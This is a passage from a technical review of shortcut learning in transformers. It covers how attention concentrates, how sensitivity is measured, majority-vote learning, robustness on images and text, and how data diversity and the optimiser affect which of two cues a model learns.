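But the exchange is a much harsher test than random replacement. A model can have low average sensitivity and still fail almost every time someone changes the one token it relies on. Varre and colleagues measured only the targeted exchange, so the 0.1 figure describes an idealised rule, not their trained models.

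Repeated tokens also make the exchange less effective. In the version with the smallest vocabulary, each label has about ten token types, so an input of 11 tokens must contain repeats. Under the ranking rule, the top type would appear more than once in nearly half of the inputs, and exchanging one copy would leave another in place.

### Which token wins

Attention tends to favour tokens that occur with only one answer, but when all tokens are equally informative, chance decides which one attracts attention.

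*Scan and Snap* analyses this question for a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token of a long sequence. It calls a token "distinct" if it appears before only one possible next token, and "common" if it appears before several. Decisive tokens are therefore distinct and frequent weak cues are common, although the definition ignores how strongly a common token favours one label. The paper proves that distinct tokens gain attention during training. It also proves that a common token loses attention if it is the only one, but the result for several common tokens needs extra conditions.

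Among the distinct tokens, attention concentrates on those that occur most often. If one distinct token starts with twice the weight of another because it occurs twice as often, the ratio keeps growing and the less frequent token drops out of the attention pattern. In a simulation with ten shared tokens and ten distinct ones for each of two classes, attention ended up on the most frequent distinct tokens.

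Attention concentrates much more slowly before one token receives all of it. Early in training, attention to the leading token grows roughly as a power of training time. After a transition point it grows only logarithmically, so the pattern appears frozen. Faster learning in the output layer makes this transition happen earlier and leaves attention more evenly spread.

*Scan and Snap* also points out that a token in a small training set may occur with only one answer, even if it occurs with several in the language as a whole. The model will then treat it as distinct. This is the third kind of rarity, in which few training examples contain a token. The analysis suggests that larger datasets suppress such spurious tokens.

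In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) describe where attention ends up if training continues indefinitely. Their model computes attention with a single trainable query vector. They first keep the values fixed and train only the attention weights, so each token has a fixed quality, defined as its value multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). Under suitable starting conditions, gradient descent moves the attention weights in a direction that separates one token in each input from all the others. As the weights grow, that token's share of attention approaches 1. This token must have higher quality than its closest competitors, but it may not have the highest quality in the input.

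They then let both the values and the attention weights vary. Here the best tokens are those that give the widest separation between the two labels when attention selects one token per input. Their proof covers the best weights under a size limit, as that limit is gradually relaxed, but it doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the same solution.

By this criterion, the decisive token is the best choice in both main settings of the two-cue experiment. If all attention goes to the decisive token, values of +1 for e1 and −1 for e2 give outputs of +1 and −1, with a sum of squared values of 2. In the 12–5 setting, a layer that spreads its attention evenly over the 17 frequent tokens needs values of 17/7 on 40 types, for a sum of 236. In the earlier comparison of weight sizes, where attention was spread over all 50 tokens, the frequent tokens had the smaller sum, at 2,041 compared with 5,000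 for the decisive token. The preferred cue in the 12–5 setting therefore depends on whether attention can become selective.

Vasudeva and colleagues' model still used the frequent tokens there, perhaps because its values fitted the data before its attention had changed much. How quickly attention changes depends partly on the learning rates.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, varied how fast the query and key weights learned relative to the values. In a simplified setting with class-specific and background tokens, they derived equations for how quickly the values and the attention scores grow. When the query and key weights learned 100 times as fast as the values, nearly all attention went to the class-specific tokens. When they learned 100 times as slowly, attention stayed nearly even across tokens. The training loss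 reached zero in both cases.

They found a similar effect in a one-layer model trained to judge whether subjects and verbs agree in number. When they multiplied the learning rate of the query and key weights by 100, attention concentrated on the relevant words in 77% of sentences, up from 42%. Accuracy rose only from 92.4% to 93.4%.

How a model stores its weights also affects its attention. The query and key weights can be two separate matrices or merged into one, and so can the value and output weights. With equal learning rates, models that kept both pairs separate often predicted correctly while giving little attention to the informative tokens. The model in the two-cue experiment also keeps both pairs separate, which is another reason to expect its attention to sharpen slowly.

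### Signals that are few, weak and rare

Selective attention has a clear advantage when a few noisy tokens carry all the information. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* studies a task modelled on finding lesions in medical scans. Every token is a vector of random noise, and in positive examples a fixed signal vector is added to a few tokens at random positions. The signal is weak compared with the noise, and positive examples may be uncommon.

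A linear classifier that averages all the tokens dilutes the signal. To classify perfectly, it needs a signal strength that grows in proportion to √L, where L is the number of tokens in the input. Attention needs only slightly more than √(2 log L), because it can give more weight to the tokens that contain the signal. For L = 10,000, √L is 100 and √(2 log L) is about 4.3. Giving the linear classifier separate weights for each position doesn't solve the problem, because the signal's position varies between examples.

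Replacing softmax with a sigmoid-like function applied to each token separately removes the advantage, and the model again needs a signal of order √L. Competition between tokens therefore makes attention useful for this task, and it also produces the concentration that Varre and colleagues found.

Those limits describe the best possible weights. The analysis of training starts with all weights at zero, so attention is even. The first gradient step can change only the output weights, which capture the signal only weakly because the model is still averaging over all tokens. The second step uses those output weights to align the query vector along the signal direction. This alignment approaches its maximum as the number of training examples grows, but it can have the wrong sign, in which case the model gives less attention to the tokens it needs. Whether this happens depends on the learning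 rates, the loss and the share of positive examples, among other things.

This result shows what attention can find, but it doesn't test whether attention favours one cue over another, because the task has only one cue. The two-cue data also lack the noise that puts averaging at a disadvantage, so uniform attention is enough to use either cue.

### How attention learns a majority vote

The frequent-token predictor is a majority vote, which a single layer can compute with even attention, but training can produce uneven attention instead. In one small experiment from 2026, a one-layer, single-head transformer learned to compute the majority of 11 bits. It represented each bit by a single number and averaged the outputs at all positions. With the Adam optimiser, training succeeded from all ten random starts. Each position in the trained models gave about three times as much weight to bits that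 matched its own as to bits that did not, and the models remained accurate on strings of 301 bits. With plain SGD, the same model stayed at chance.

A short calculation suggests why the ratio is three. Take a string with six +1s and five −1s. At each +1 position, the weighted average is (6 × 3 − 5)/(6 × 3 + 5) = 0.565. At each −1 position, it is (6 − 5 × 3)/(6 + 5 × 3) = −0.429. The mean over all 11 positions is 0.113, compared with 1/11 = 0.091 for even attention. If r is the ratio of the weights, a very narrow lead grows by a factor of

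(r² + 4r − 1)/(r + 1)²

This factor is 1 for even attention, peaks at 1.25 when r = 3, and falls back towards 1 as r increases further. The trained models therefore ended up close to the ratio that enlarges narrow leads the most. Their attention was no longer even, but it was still spread over many tokens because no single token could determine the label.

Narrow leads matter because they are common in random strings. With 11 bits, 45% of votes split 6 to 5. The 12–5 setting is easier because every input has a lead of seven. This wider lead may help explain how Vasudeva and colleagues' model learned a majority vote with SGD.

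More general versions of the task may be much harder. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves lower bounds on the error of transformers and other differentiable models trained by gradient descent to learn majority functions. So even if a transformer can represent a majority function, training may not learn it.

### Where concentration and low sensitivity conflict

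The number of heads explains part of the apparent conflict. Suppose each head attends to a different token and all heads count equally towards the prediction. Changing one token can reverse the prediction if there is one head, but the same change produces a tie if there are two, and leaves a 3 to 1 majority for the original label if there are four. Each head's attention can therefore be highly concentrated while the model has low sensitivity, which fits the results of Varre and colleagues for larger models.

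The heads may all attend to the same positions at first and specialise only later. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained three-head models on sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions, one more strongly than the others. After 60 steps, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. With less training data, the models went through fewer of these stages. Extra heads may therefore provide little protection early in training or on small datasets. Heads with identical starting weights never separated.

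The 12–5 result and the test in which any token would do both involve models with one layer and one head, so the number of heads can't explain the difference between them. The position of the decisive tokens in the two-cue data is more informative. In the 3–2 setting, the decisive token appears three times. The model ignores word order, so even if all the attention goes to that token type, the three copies share it equally and the vote lead is still 3. Concentration and low sensitivity therefore predict the same result.

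In the 12–5 setting, the decisive token appears only once. Low sensitivity predicts that the model will use the frequent tokens, while concentration predicts that it will use the decisive one. The model used the frequent tokens. In the test by Varre and colleagues, however, a single head came to depend on one token, as concentration predicts, so neither tendency can be a general rule for one-head models.

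Signal strength and the timing of attention could explain both results. In the 12–5 setting, the frequent tokens have a stronger combined signal from the first gradient step, and the model can fit the data before its attention becomes selective. In the other test, every token supports the correct label, so no competing cue limits the feedback between attention and values.

Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the 12–5 experiment with a much higher learning rate for the query and key weights, so that attention could concentrate on the decisive token before the values fit the data. Accuracy on flipped inputs should fall towards 0% if the timing of attention matters, and stay high if the model learns the less sensitive predictor regardless of how it is trained.

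## Do transformers trained on real images and text show the same preference?

Transformers trained on ordinary image and text datasets are usually less sensitive than other networks trained on the same data, meaning that a small disturbance changes their answers less often. Vasudeva and colleagues measured this for a range of architectures, most of which are now several years old. Low sensitivity is compatible both with reading one decisive part of the input and with combining many weak hints, so these results don't show which the models do.

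### Images

The main image test uses CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained five networks on it to similar accuracy on the training images. Two were vision transformers (ViTs), whose tokens are square patches of the photograph. Two others, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The fifth, ConvMixer, cuts the image into patches like a transformer but processes them with convolutions.

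Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, divided into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Because noise is added to one patch at a time, multiplying the sensitivity by 64 gives the average number of patches per image where noise changes the prediction.

| Network | Sensitivity | Patches per image that change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.3673 | 23.5 |
| ConvMixer | 0.0829 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0827 | 5.3 |
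| ViT-small | 0.0050 | 0.3 |
| ViT-simple | 0.0014 | 0.1 |

The gap is smaller on other datasets. On photographs of house numbers, the sensitivity was 0.0147 for ViT-small and 0.0516 for ResNet-18. On small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), it was 0.0098 for the transformer, 0.0453 for a convolutional network, and 0.0505 and 0.0559 for two fully connected networks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, it was 0.0191 for a pretrained transformer and 0.0342 for a pretrained convolutional network. These two models had the same accuracy, but the transformer has about ten times as many weights, so its size may account for some of the difference.

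The learning rates are another possible cause. On CIFAR-10, ViT-small was trained with a rate of 0.1 and ResNet-18 with 0.001. Larger steps tend to lead to solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, and such solutions may also tolerate changes in the input. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on Fashion-MNIST the transformer and one of the fully connected networks both used 0.1, and the fully connected network was still almost six times as sensitive.

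### Text

For text, Vasudeva and colleagues used two datasets in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC has about 4,000 training pairs, and QQP has 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora. They compared an LSTM with RoBERTa, a transformer, using four layers and random starting weights for both. They also tested a version of RoBERTa with ReLU instead of softmax in its attention layers.

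| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa with softmax | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa with ReLU | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The LSTM is 75 times as sensitive as the softmax transformer on MRPC, but only three times as sensitive on QQP. The MRPC figure should be treated with some caution because about two-thirds of the dataset's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would be right on most of them and have a sensitivity of 0. The published plots for text show sensitivity but not accuracy, so we can't tell how much the transformers improved on always giving that answer. QQP has about 90 times as much training data, so it is probably the safer comparison.

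LSTMs were also more sensitive before any training, so training does not explain the whole gap. The lower values with ReLU fit the earlier finding that softmax concentrates attention and ReLU does not, because a model that attends to few tokens reacts more strongly when one of them changes. The researchers suggest the same explanation.

GPT-2, another transformer from 2019, had a sensitivity between those of RoBERTa and the LSTM on QQP. Each of its positions can attend only to earlier tokens. Like LSTMs, it was relatively sensitive to the most recent tokens. RoBERTa's sensitivity was nearly even across positions, except for a peak at the special opening token, which gathers information for the classification.

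A model can be equally sensitive to all positions on average without using every word. "Masterpiece" can appear anywhere in a film review, so a model that read only that word would show this pattern over many reviews. Sensitivity also looks less even in pretrained models. Haris and colleagues found that the first and last tokens had the most influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, although every token had some.

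The contrast with LSTMs seems to extend to Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a running summary through the text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025), the nearest tokens influenced Mamba most, while Pythia transformers responded most to the beginning and end of the text. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average gradient sensitivity of 76 for Mamba and 18 for GPT-2, though Mamba's values varied widely. Gradient sensitivity measures how far the outputs move, not how often the prediction changes.

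### What the controls rule out

Dividing images into patches does not by itself explain why transformers are insensitive, because ConvMixer does this too and its sensitivity is almost identical to ResNet-18's. The comparison doesn't isolate attention, however, because ConvMixer also uses convolutions where a transformer has fully connected layers.

Vasudeva and colleagues also trained ViT-small with Adam instead of SGD, which raised its sensitivity only slightly. They report this check only for the transformer, so it doesn't show how much the optimiser affects the gap between architectures. Varying the depth from 4 to 10 layers and the number of attention heads from 16 to 32 also made little difference.

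A model with a single head might depend more on individual tokens than one with 16. In a comparison on handwritten digits, a transformer with two layers and one head was less sensitive than a fully connected network with the same training accuracy. The researchers tested sensitivity by replacing patches instead of adding noise.

The kind of noise affects the size of the sensitivity gap more than its direction. On CIFAR-10, the transformers were less sensitive at every noise variance from 0.5 to 10, and the gap grew with the variance. Spreading weaker noise over the whole image narrowed the gap. On QQP, the same change raised the LSTM's sensitivity to 0.11 and RoBERTa's to 0.05, which reduced the ratio between them from 3 to 2.2.

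### Training for lower sensitivity

Architectures differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish that low sensitivity makes a model robust. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore kept the architecture fixed and lowered the sensitivity of ViT-small by two methods. One adds noisy copies of the training images with their original labels. The other adds a penalty when noise in one random patch changes the model's output:

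total error = classification error + 0.25 × (output for original − output for noisy copy)²

The noisy copies reduced sensitivity from 0.0050 to 0.0007, and the penalty reduced it to 0.0026.

The researchers also tested the models on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with added blur, fog, frost, pixelation and other corruptions. The ordinary transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks on almost all of these, including many that look nothing like random noise. Training for lower sensitivity increased accuracy further, mainly on noise and blur. This is better evidence that sensitivity matters, but the models may also have improved because they had seen noise during training. The learning rate also changed, from 0.1 to 0.2 with the noisy copies and to 0.16 with the penalty.

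The penalty also made the model more tolerant of changes to its weights. Very small random changes altered 53% of the ordinary model's predictions, but 40% with the penalty. In a linear model, the two kinds of tolerance are directly related. If the output is θ·x, where θ is the list of weights, adding Δx to the input changes the output by θ·Δx. Adding

Δθ = (θ·Δx / ‖x‖²) x

to the weights changes it by exactly the same amount. For transformers, the evidence for this connection is experimental.

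In text, the benefit can be limited to the kind of disturbance used in training. Tao, Friedland and Kong (*When Is Noise Response Universal?*, 2026) trained two copies of BERT to represent sentences, one of them partly on text with random character errors. When they replaced a tenth of the characters in the test sentences, the copy trained on errors kept 59% of its performance, compared with 52% for the other. This training helped only against character errors. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on noisy text improved its accuracy on film-review sentiment by 19% at a noise rate of 30%, with no loss on clean text.

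A penalty can also work for language models. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) adds a stability term during training. The resulting model degrades less when its token embeddings are noisy, and its advantage grows as the noise increases.

### Larger language models

Recent studies of larger models mostly compare transformers with one another. Tao and colleagues tested 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters by deleting words or changing characters and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. The models responded almost identically to deleted words, with a typical spread of 2.0% around their average, compared with 4.8% for changed characters. This is partly because one wrong character can split a word into several unrelated tokens. Changing one character altered about three tokens on average, while deleting a word altered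 between 1.0 and 1.7. A typo therefore often disturbs the input more than the one-token changes that define sensitivity.

The same study suggests that the training objective can matter as much as the architecture. Eight older transformer text encoders lost performance as words were removed, with fitted decay rates from 2.1 to 9.7. The researchers then gave all eight the same short training, which rewards similar vectors for sentences with related meanings, and the rates all fell to between 1.41 and 1.57.

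Attention to the start of the text may help make large models less sensitive to small changes in the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies the special token that usually opens a prompt and has little meaning of its own. This token receives almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B in a typical prompt. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the model when the opening token was removed. Removing the token also makes the input unfamiliar, which may contribute to the effect, but the result suggests that concentrated attention doesn't always make a model sensitive. If most of the attention goes to a token with no information about the answer, the other words have less weight, so changing one of them matters less.

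Current models are sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench* (2026), commercial frontier models lost about as much accuracy from altered prompts as open-weight models did. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests 23 models and finds that replacing words lowers scores more than rearranging sentences does. Larger models were more robust on some benchmarks and more fragile on another.

Increasing model size also helps with some edits more than others. *FLUKE* (2025) compares three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematical word problems. Measured fragility to spelling changes fell from 10% with 8 billion parameters to 2% with 70 billion, and stayed at 2% with 405 billion. For edits involving negation, it was 22%, 17% and 18%, respectively. None of these three studies compares transformers with other architectures at equal accuracy, so they don't test the original claim.

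### Low sensitivity does not identify the cue

In the artificial two-cue data, Vasudeva and colleagues knew both cues, made them equally accurate and then made them conflict. They did none of this in their comparisons on real data. CIFAR-10 may contain several equally good cues for each class, or one cue that is better than the rest, and the sensitivity figures don't distinguish these cases.

We also can't tell from these figures how many cues a model uses. If a model reads only one of the 64 patches in each photograph, noise in the other 63 has no effect, so its sensitivity is at most 1/64, or about 0.016. ViT-small's sensitivity of 0.0050 is below this limit, so the model could be relying on one decisive patch per image, with noise there changing the prediction about a third of the time. It could also be combining evidence from many patches, so that noise in any one of them seldom matters.

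Language models provide a concrete example of this ambiguity. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They removed all the nouns and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

share retained = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

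On the older MNLI dataset, the seven models that answered without first writing out their reasoning retained 36% to 70%. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool language models, the same seven retained 14% to 29%. The eighth model, which reasoned before answering, retained similar shares on both datasets. The seven models likely retained more on MNLI because its contradictions often contain words such as "not" or "never", which remain when the nouns are removed.

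To check this, the researchers assembled new sentence pairs that no model could have seen. Some imitated MNLI, while others avoided its best-known giveaway words. Without nouns, all eight models retained more on the imitations (50% to 75%) than on the other pairs (37% to 57%). The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not". All seven models in this test retained less on the imitations (42% to 59%) than on the other pairs (62% to 74%).

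The same model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on whether the disturbance removes its cue. Random noise on one token at a time would mostly miss a word like "not". In a 20-word input, a model that depended entirely on that word would have a sensitivity of at most 0.05. The models did not depend entirely on such words, however, since they correctly answered 93% to 98% of the unaltered pairs that had no giveaway words.

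## What else decides which of two predictive cues a model learns?

The cue a model learns also depends on how easily it can extract each cue, on the make-up of the training data and on the training method. Researchers have varied all three in experiments where two cues compete. In the two main settings of the two-cue experiment, most of these factors push the model towards the same tokens as low sensitivity does. Elsewhere they can push it the other way. For example, when researchers made the training data more diverse, models switched to the more sensitive of two rules, although both rules fitted every training example.

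### Availability

Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. Real data usually mix the two up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generate artificial data in which they can set each one separately. Every example starts as two hidden numbers, one per cue, whose signs indicate the label with a chosen reliability. The input is then

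x = α₁z₁w₁ + α₂z₂w₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the hidden numbers, w₁ and w₂ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and α₁ and α₂ are scale factors. Raising α₁ makes the first cue more available without making it any more predictive. The researchers can also make a cue less available by passing it through random network layers, which the model then has to undo.

A trained model's bias score is how much more closely its answers follow one cue than the other, minus the same figure for the statistically best classifier. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied too much on the amplified one. With a scale factor 64 times as large, they still did so when that cue was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

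In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, an image network likewise relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a network more accurate on birds shown against the wrong kind of background.

In the two-cue data, the number of positions a cue fills is not comparable to the size of a shape. Frequent tokens fill more positions than decisive tokens in both main settings, yet the model learned the decisive tokens in the 3–2 setting. All the pixels of a shape have the same colour, whereas frequent tokens partly contradict one another and are spread over many types.

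A better counterpart to amplification is the distance between the labels' average inputs along each cue. If inputs are lists of token counts, the squared distance is 2n_s² for the decisive tokens and 2L²/m for the frequent ones. Their ratio, n_s² : L²/m, is the same as in the first-gradient-step calculation. Availability in this sense therefore agrees with sensitivity in both main settings, and it disagrees with sensitivity in the same untested settings where signal strength does, such as (1, 17, 3, 20).

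One of the theoretical results seems to conflict with this. Hermann and colleagues calculate that very wide two-layer networks with ReLU favour the more available of two equally predictive cues, while linear networks do not. The two-cue model is linear in the token counts as long as its attention stays even, so the linear result would seem to apply to it. But the cues in their data are sometimes wrong, which gives a linear model a single best way to weight them, whatever their scale. Neither cue is ever wrong in the two-cue data, so many weightings fit, and scale can affect which one training reaches.

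### Feature strength in a pretrained model

A set of experiments from 2026 extends this kind of test to 37 features of ordinary text, using the small pretrained language model Qwen3-1.7B. In one case, the experimenters trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, so both the language and the presence of code predicted the label perfectly. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code shows which feature it follows. They repeated this for 663 pairs of features, and for each pair they also trained a classifier on the opposite pairing, which in this example meant separating English code from Spanish prose.

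The margin of a contest is the classifier's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its two answers) in favour of one feature, averaged over both kinds of test passage. The experimenters then gave each feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

margin for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The strengths work like chess ratings. When calculated from all the pairs but one, they correctly predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

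Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t") were among the strongest features. Both affect the whole passage, so changing one word leaves them intact, and a preference for low sensitivity would predict their success. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, and sensitivity doesn't explain why. The experimenters rewrote some passages so that every sentence was a blatant lie and changing one word couldn't make the passage honest. In the examples they give, the model still followed emotional tone or the use of the first person instead. Making the losing feature more intense moved fine-tuned models by about 3.7 units of log-odds on average, while clear-cut contests had margins of 10 to 30. What the model learned in pretraining probably matters more here than how much of the text supports a feature.

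The closest match to a decisive token was a single planted word, such as "walnut", that appeared once in every passage of one class. For probes that average over the passage, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the average activation, which is another form of signal strength. But many of the planted marks were much stronger in fine-tuned models than their effect on the activations would suggest. The experimenters tentatively suggest that fine-tuned models can use attention to pick them out. If so, fine-tuning can favour a decisive token even though replacing that one word could change the answer, contrary to what sensitivity would predict.

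About 40% of the fine-tuning runs on closely matched features produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input. Such a model would score 50% on the flipped-token test, so a score near 50% in the tied setting of the two-cue experiment would not necessarily mean that the model weighs both cues equally. These results are provisional. Language models wrote most of the passages, and the main experimenter gave the overall story around an 80% chance of being correct.

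### Exceptions to the shortcut

*When Data Imbalance Helps* studies a shortcut that sometimes gives the wrong answer, unlike either cue in the two-cue data. Each input contains five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to check whether the largest number is odd or even. The researchers vary r, the share of training examples for which the shortcut gives the correct label. At r = 0.5 the shortcut is no better than guessing, and at r = 0.9 it fails on one example in ten.

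They test the models only on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A run counts as generalising if the model gets all 2,048 of these inputs right in at least one of the regular checks during training. The table shows the share of 30 runs that generalised.

| Model | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
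| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At r = 0.9, the one-layer, one-head models ended up putting 98.7% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 11.4% at r = 0.5. A more reliable shortcut therefore kept the smallest models relying on it but helped those with two layers.

The proposed explanation is that once the model has learned the shortcut, most of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions, because examples a model already gets right contribute almost nothing. At r = 0.9, the exceptions' gradient was about 9 times as large as that of the other examples in the one-layer, one-head models, and about 17 times as large in the two-layer, two-head models. A second layer may let the model learn the sum while it still uses the shortcut. At r = 0.5, the model never comes to rely on the shortcut, so this imbalance never develops.

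The researchers did not intervene on the gradients to confirm this explanation. The benefit of a second layer also depended on the task. When the label was the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, a one-layer model did best, at 50%, while no two-layer model exceeded 27%. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached perfect accuracy at r = 0.9, but 15 of those 21 later fell back towards the shortcut.

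The sum rule is more sensitive to input changes than the shortcut. Replacing one of five random numbers with another changes whether the sum is odd or even half the time, but changes the shortcut's answer only about 16% of the time. At r = 0.9, one-layer models stayed with the shortcut, while most two-layer, two-head models ended up learning the sum rule. This doesn't refute a bias toward less sensitive rules, because only the sum rule fits all the training examples.

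In the film reviews, the equivalent of r = 0.9 would be "travesty" appearing in one favourable review out of ten, with the mild words still leaning the right way. These exceptions would keep moving the model towards the frequent tokens, however sensitive a vote of those tokens was. A one-layer model might escape the shortcut here because it can count votes with uniform attention, whereas determining whether a sum is odd is much harder. Exceptions also moved classifiers towards the weaker feature in the feature-strength experiments, where the effect depended on the number of exceptions rather than their share of the data.

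### Diversity of the training examples

More varied data can change the learned rule even when the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) train models on sequences in which a special trigger token appears twice. The model has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first. In the training data, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and its following token equals the number between them and the second trigger. The right answer is therefore always in the middle of the sequence, and a model can copy it from there without looking for the trigger. The general rule, called an induction head, is to find the earlier trigger and copy what follows it. Only this rule still works when the two gaps differ.

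Let q be the share of training sequences with a gap of length ℓ. Kawata and colleagues measure diversity by

R = (largest value of q/ℓ) / (sum of q/ℓ over all gap lengths)

R is 1 if every gap has length 3, and about 0.27 if lengths 3 to 8 are equally common. The paper proves two results for a one-layer model that takes one large gradient step on its value matrix and then one on its attention matrix. The model learns the general rule when R is below one threshold, and it fails on some uneven sequences when R is above another. Both thresholds are of order 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens.

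The positional shortcut needs a separate link from the final position to the middle one for each sequence length. With many lengths, the training signal is split among these links. The general rule uses the same link at every length, so its signal accumulates. More kinds of trigger favor the shortcut, because the general rule needs a separate link for each kind. Kawata and colleagues also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer with AdamW and found the same change of rule, though more gradual.

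This result is harder to reconcile with a general low-sensitivity bias, because both rules remain correct on all the training data however diverse it is. The positional rule depends on one token, the one in the middle. The general rule depends on three, namely the two triggers and the token to be copied. In a nine-token sequence, replacing a random token would therefore change the positional rule's answer about 11% of the time and the general rule's about 33% of the time. Greater diversity moves the model towards the more sensitive rule. (These figures are for pure rules, and the trained models contain some of each.)

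Increasing the number of frequent types, m, has the same diluting effect in the two-cue data, because spreading the vote over more types weakens the signal from each. Giving each label k decisive types instead of one would likewise reduce the decisive tokens' signal from n_s² to n_s²/k. In the proposed setting (3, 17, 7, 20), where both pure predictors have a sensitivity of 0, the decisive tokens' signal is 3.7 times as strong as the frequent tokens'. With five decisive types per label, the frequent tokens' signal would be about 1.4 times as strong as the decisive tokens'. Both sensitivities would still be 0, so they could not explain a switch in which cue the model learns between these two versions.

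### Repetition and the order of learning

A token that appears several times in an input gives attention an easier target. *The emergence of sparse attention* studies a task in which one relevant token determines the answer, and derives how long a simplified model takes to begin making progress:

waiting time ∝ T√d / B

T is the length of the input, d is the number of entries in each token vector, and B is the number of copies of the relevant token. By this formula, attention would find three copies of "masterpiece" three times as fast as one. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the measured advantage of extra copies was smaller, so attention would find three copies about 2.4 times as fast as one.

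Repetition therefore favours the decisive tokens more in the 3–2 setting than in the 12–5 setting, and so does sensitivity. A fourth, fifth or sixth copy would shorten the wait further, but the decisive-token predictor's sensitivity would stay at 0, where it already is with three copies.

When the researchers instead repeated a token across examples, by sometimes putting the same one in the relevant position, the model improved sooner, even on inputs without that token, though more realistic models could overfit to it. The decisive tokens are an extreme case of this repetition, since the same two types play this role in every input. The repetition should help attention find them in both main settings, but the model still used the frequent tokens in the 12–5 setting. This is probably because the frequent tokens provide a competing cue, which the repetition experiments lack. The model can use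 a vote of frequent tokens before its attention becomes selective.

Other parts of a transformer can also learn a common association before attention learns to use the context. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger was followed half the time by a target token and half the time by a generic token. The generic token was always the same, but the target varied between sequences, so the model had to find it in the text. The model first learned to predict the generic token, mainly in its second feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Attention later learned to pick out the target. When they removed that feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 98%.

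The two-cue model has no feed-forward layers. In a full transformer, such a layer could learn early which label each token type favours, and averaging over positions would then combine this evidence. This would probably help the cue with the stronger signal and leave less for attention to learn. That account does not involve sensitivity. However, the comparison is loose because the target and the generic token are answers to be predicted, not two cues for the same label.

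### The optimiser

SGD increases the weights on cues with a strong signal fastest, whereas Adam's first step changes all the weights by about the same amount. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) find that this difference changes which features a network learns. (The lead author also led the two-cue experiment.) They prove that, on a simple artificial dataset, two-layer ReLU networks learn to use one feature when trained with gradient descent and two when trained with a simplified version of Adam.

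One of their experiments closely resembles the flipped-token test. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, with a red patch in the corner of every 0 and a green patch on the other digits. After they swapped the colours, accuracy was 66.6% for the network trained with SGD and 86% for the one trained with Adam, so the Adam-trained network relied more on the digits. The SGD figure is hard to interpret, because always answering "1 or 2" would be right about two-thirds of the time if the three digits were equally common.

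A test on strings of bits gives clearer evidence. One bit agreed with the label 90% of the time, and a more complicated function of eight bits always did. After training, the researchers refitted only the last layer to measure how well the network's internal features could reproduce each cue. With SGD, the correlation was 0.78 for the single bit and 0.51 for the complicated function. With Adam, it was 0.36 for the single bit and 0.87 for the complicated function.

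For the two-cue data, Adam's equal steps would give every informative token about the same weight at first. The prediction on a flipped input then depends on whether n_s or the actual vote lead L is larger, instead of on how n_s² compares with L²/m. With 32 frequent tokens, rounding reduces L from the intended 7 to 6. The table compares the two optimisers under even attention. It ignores sampling noise, which would also make Adam move the weights of irrelevant tokens at random.

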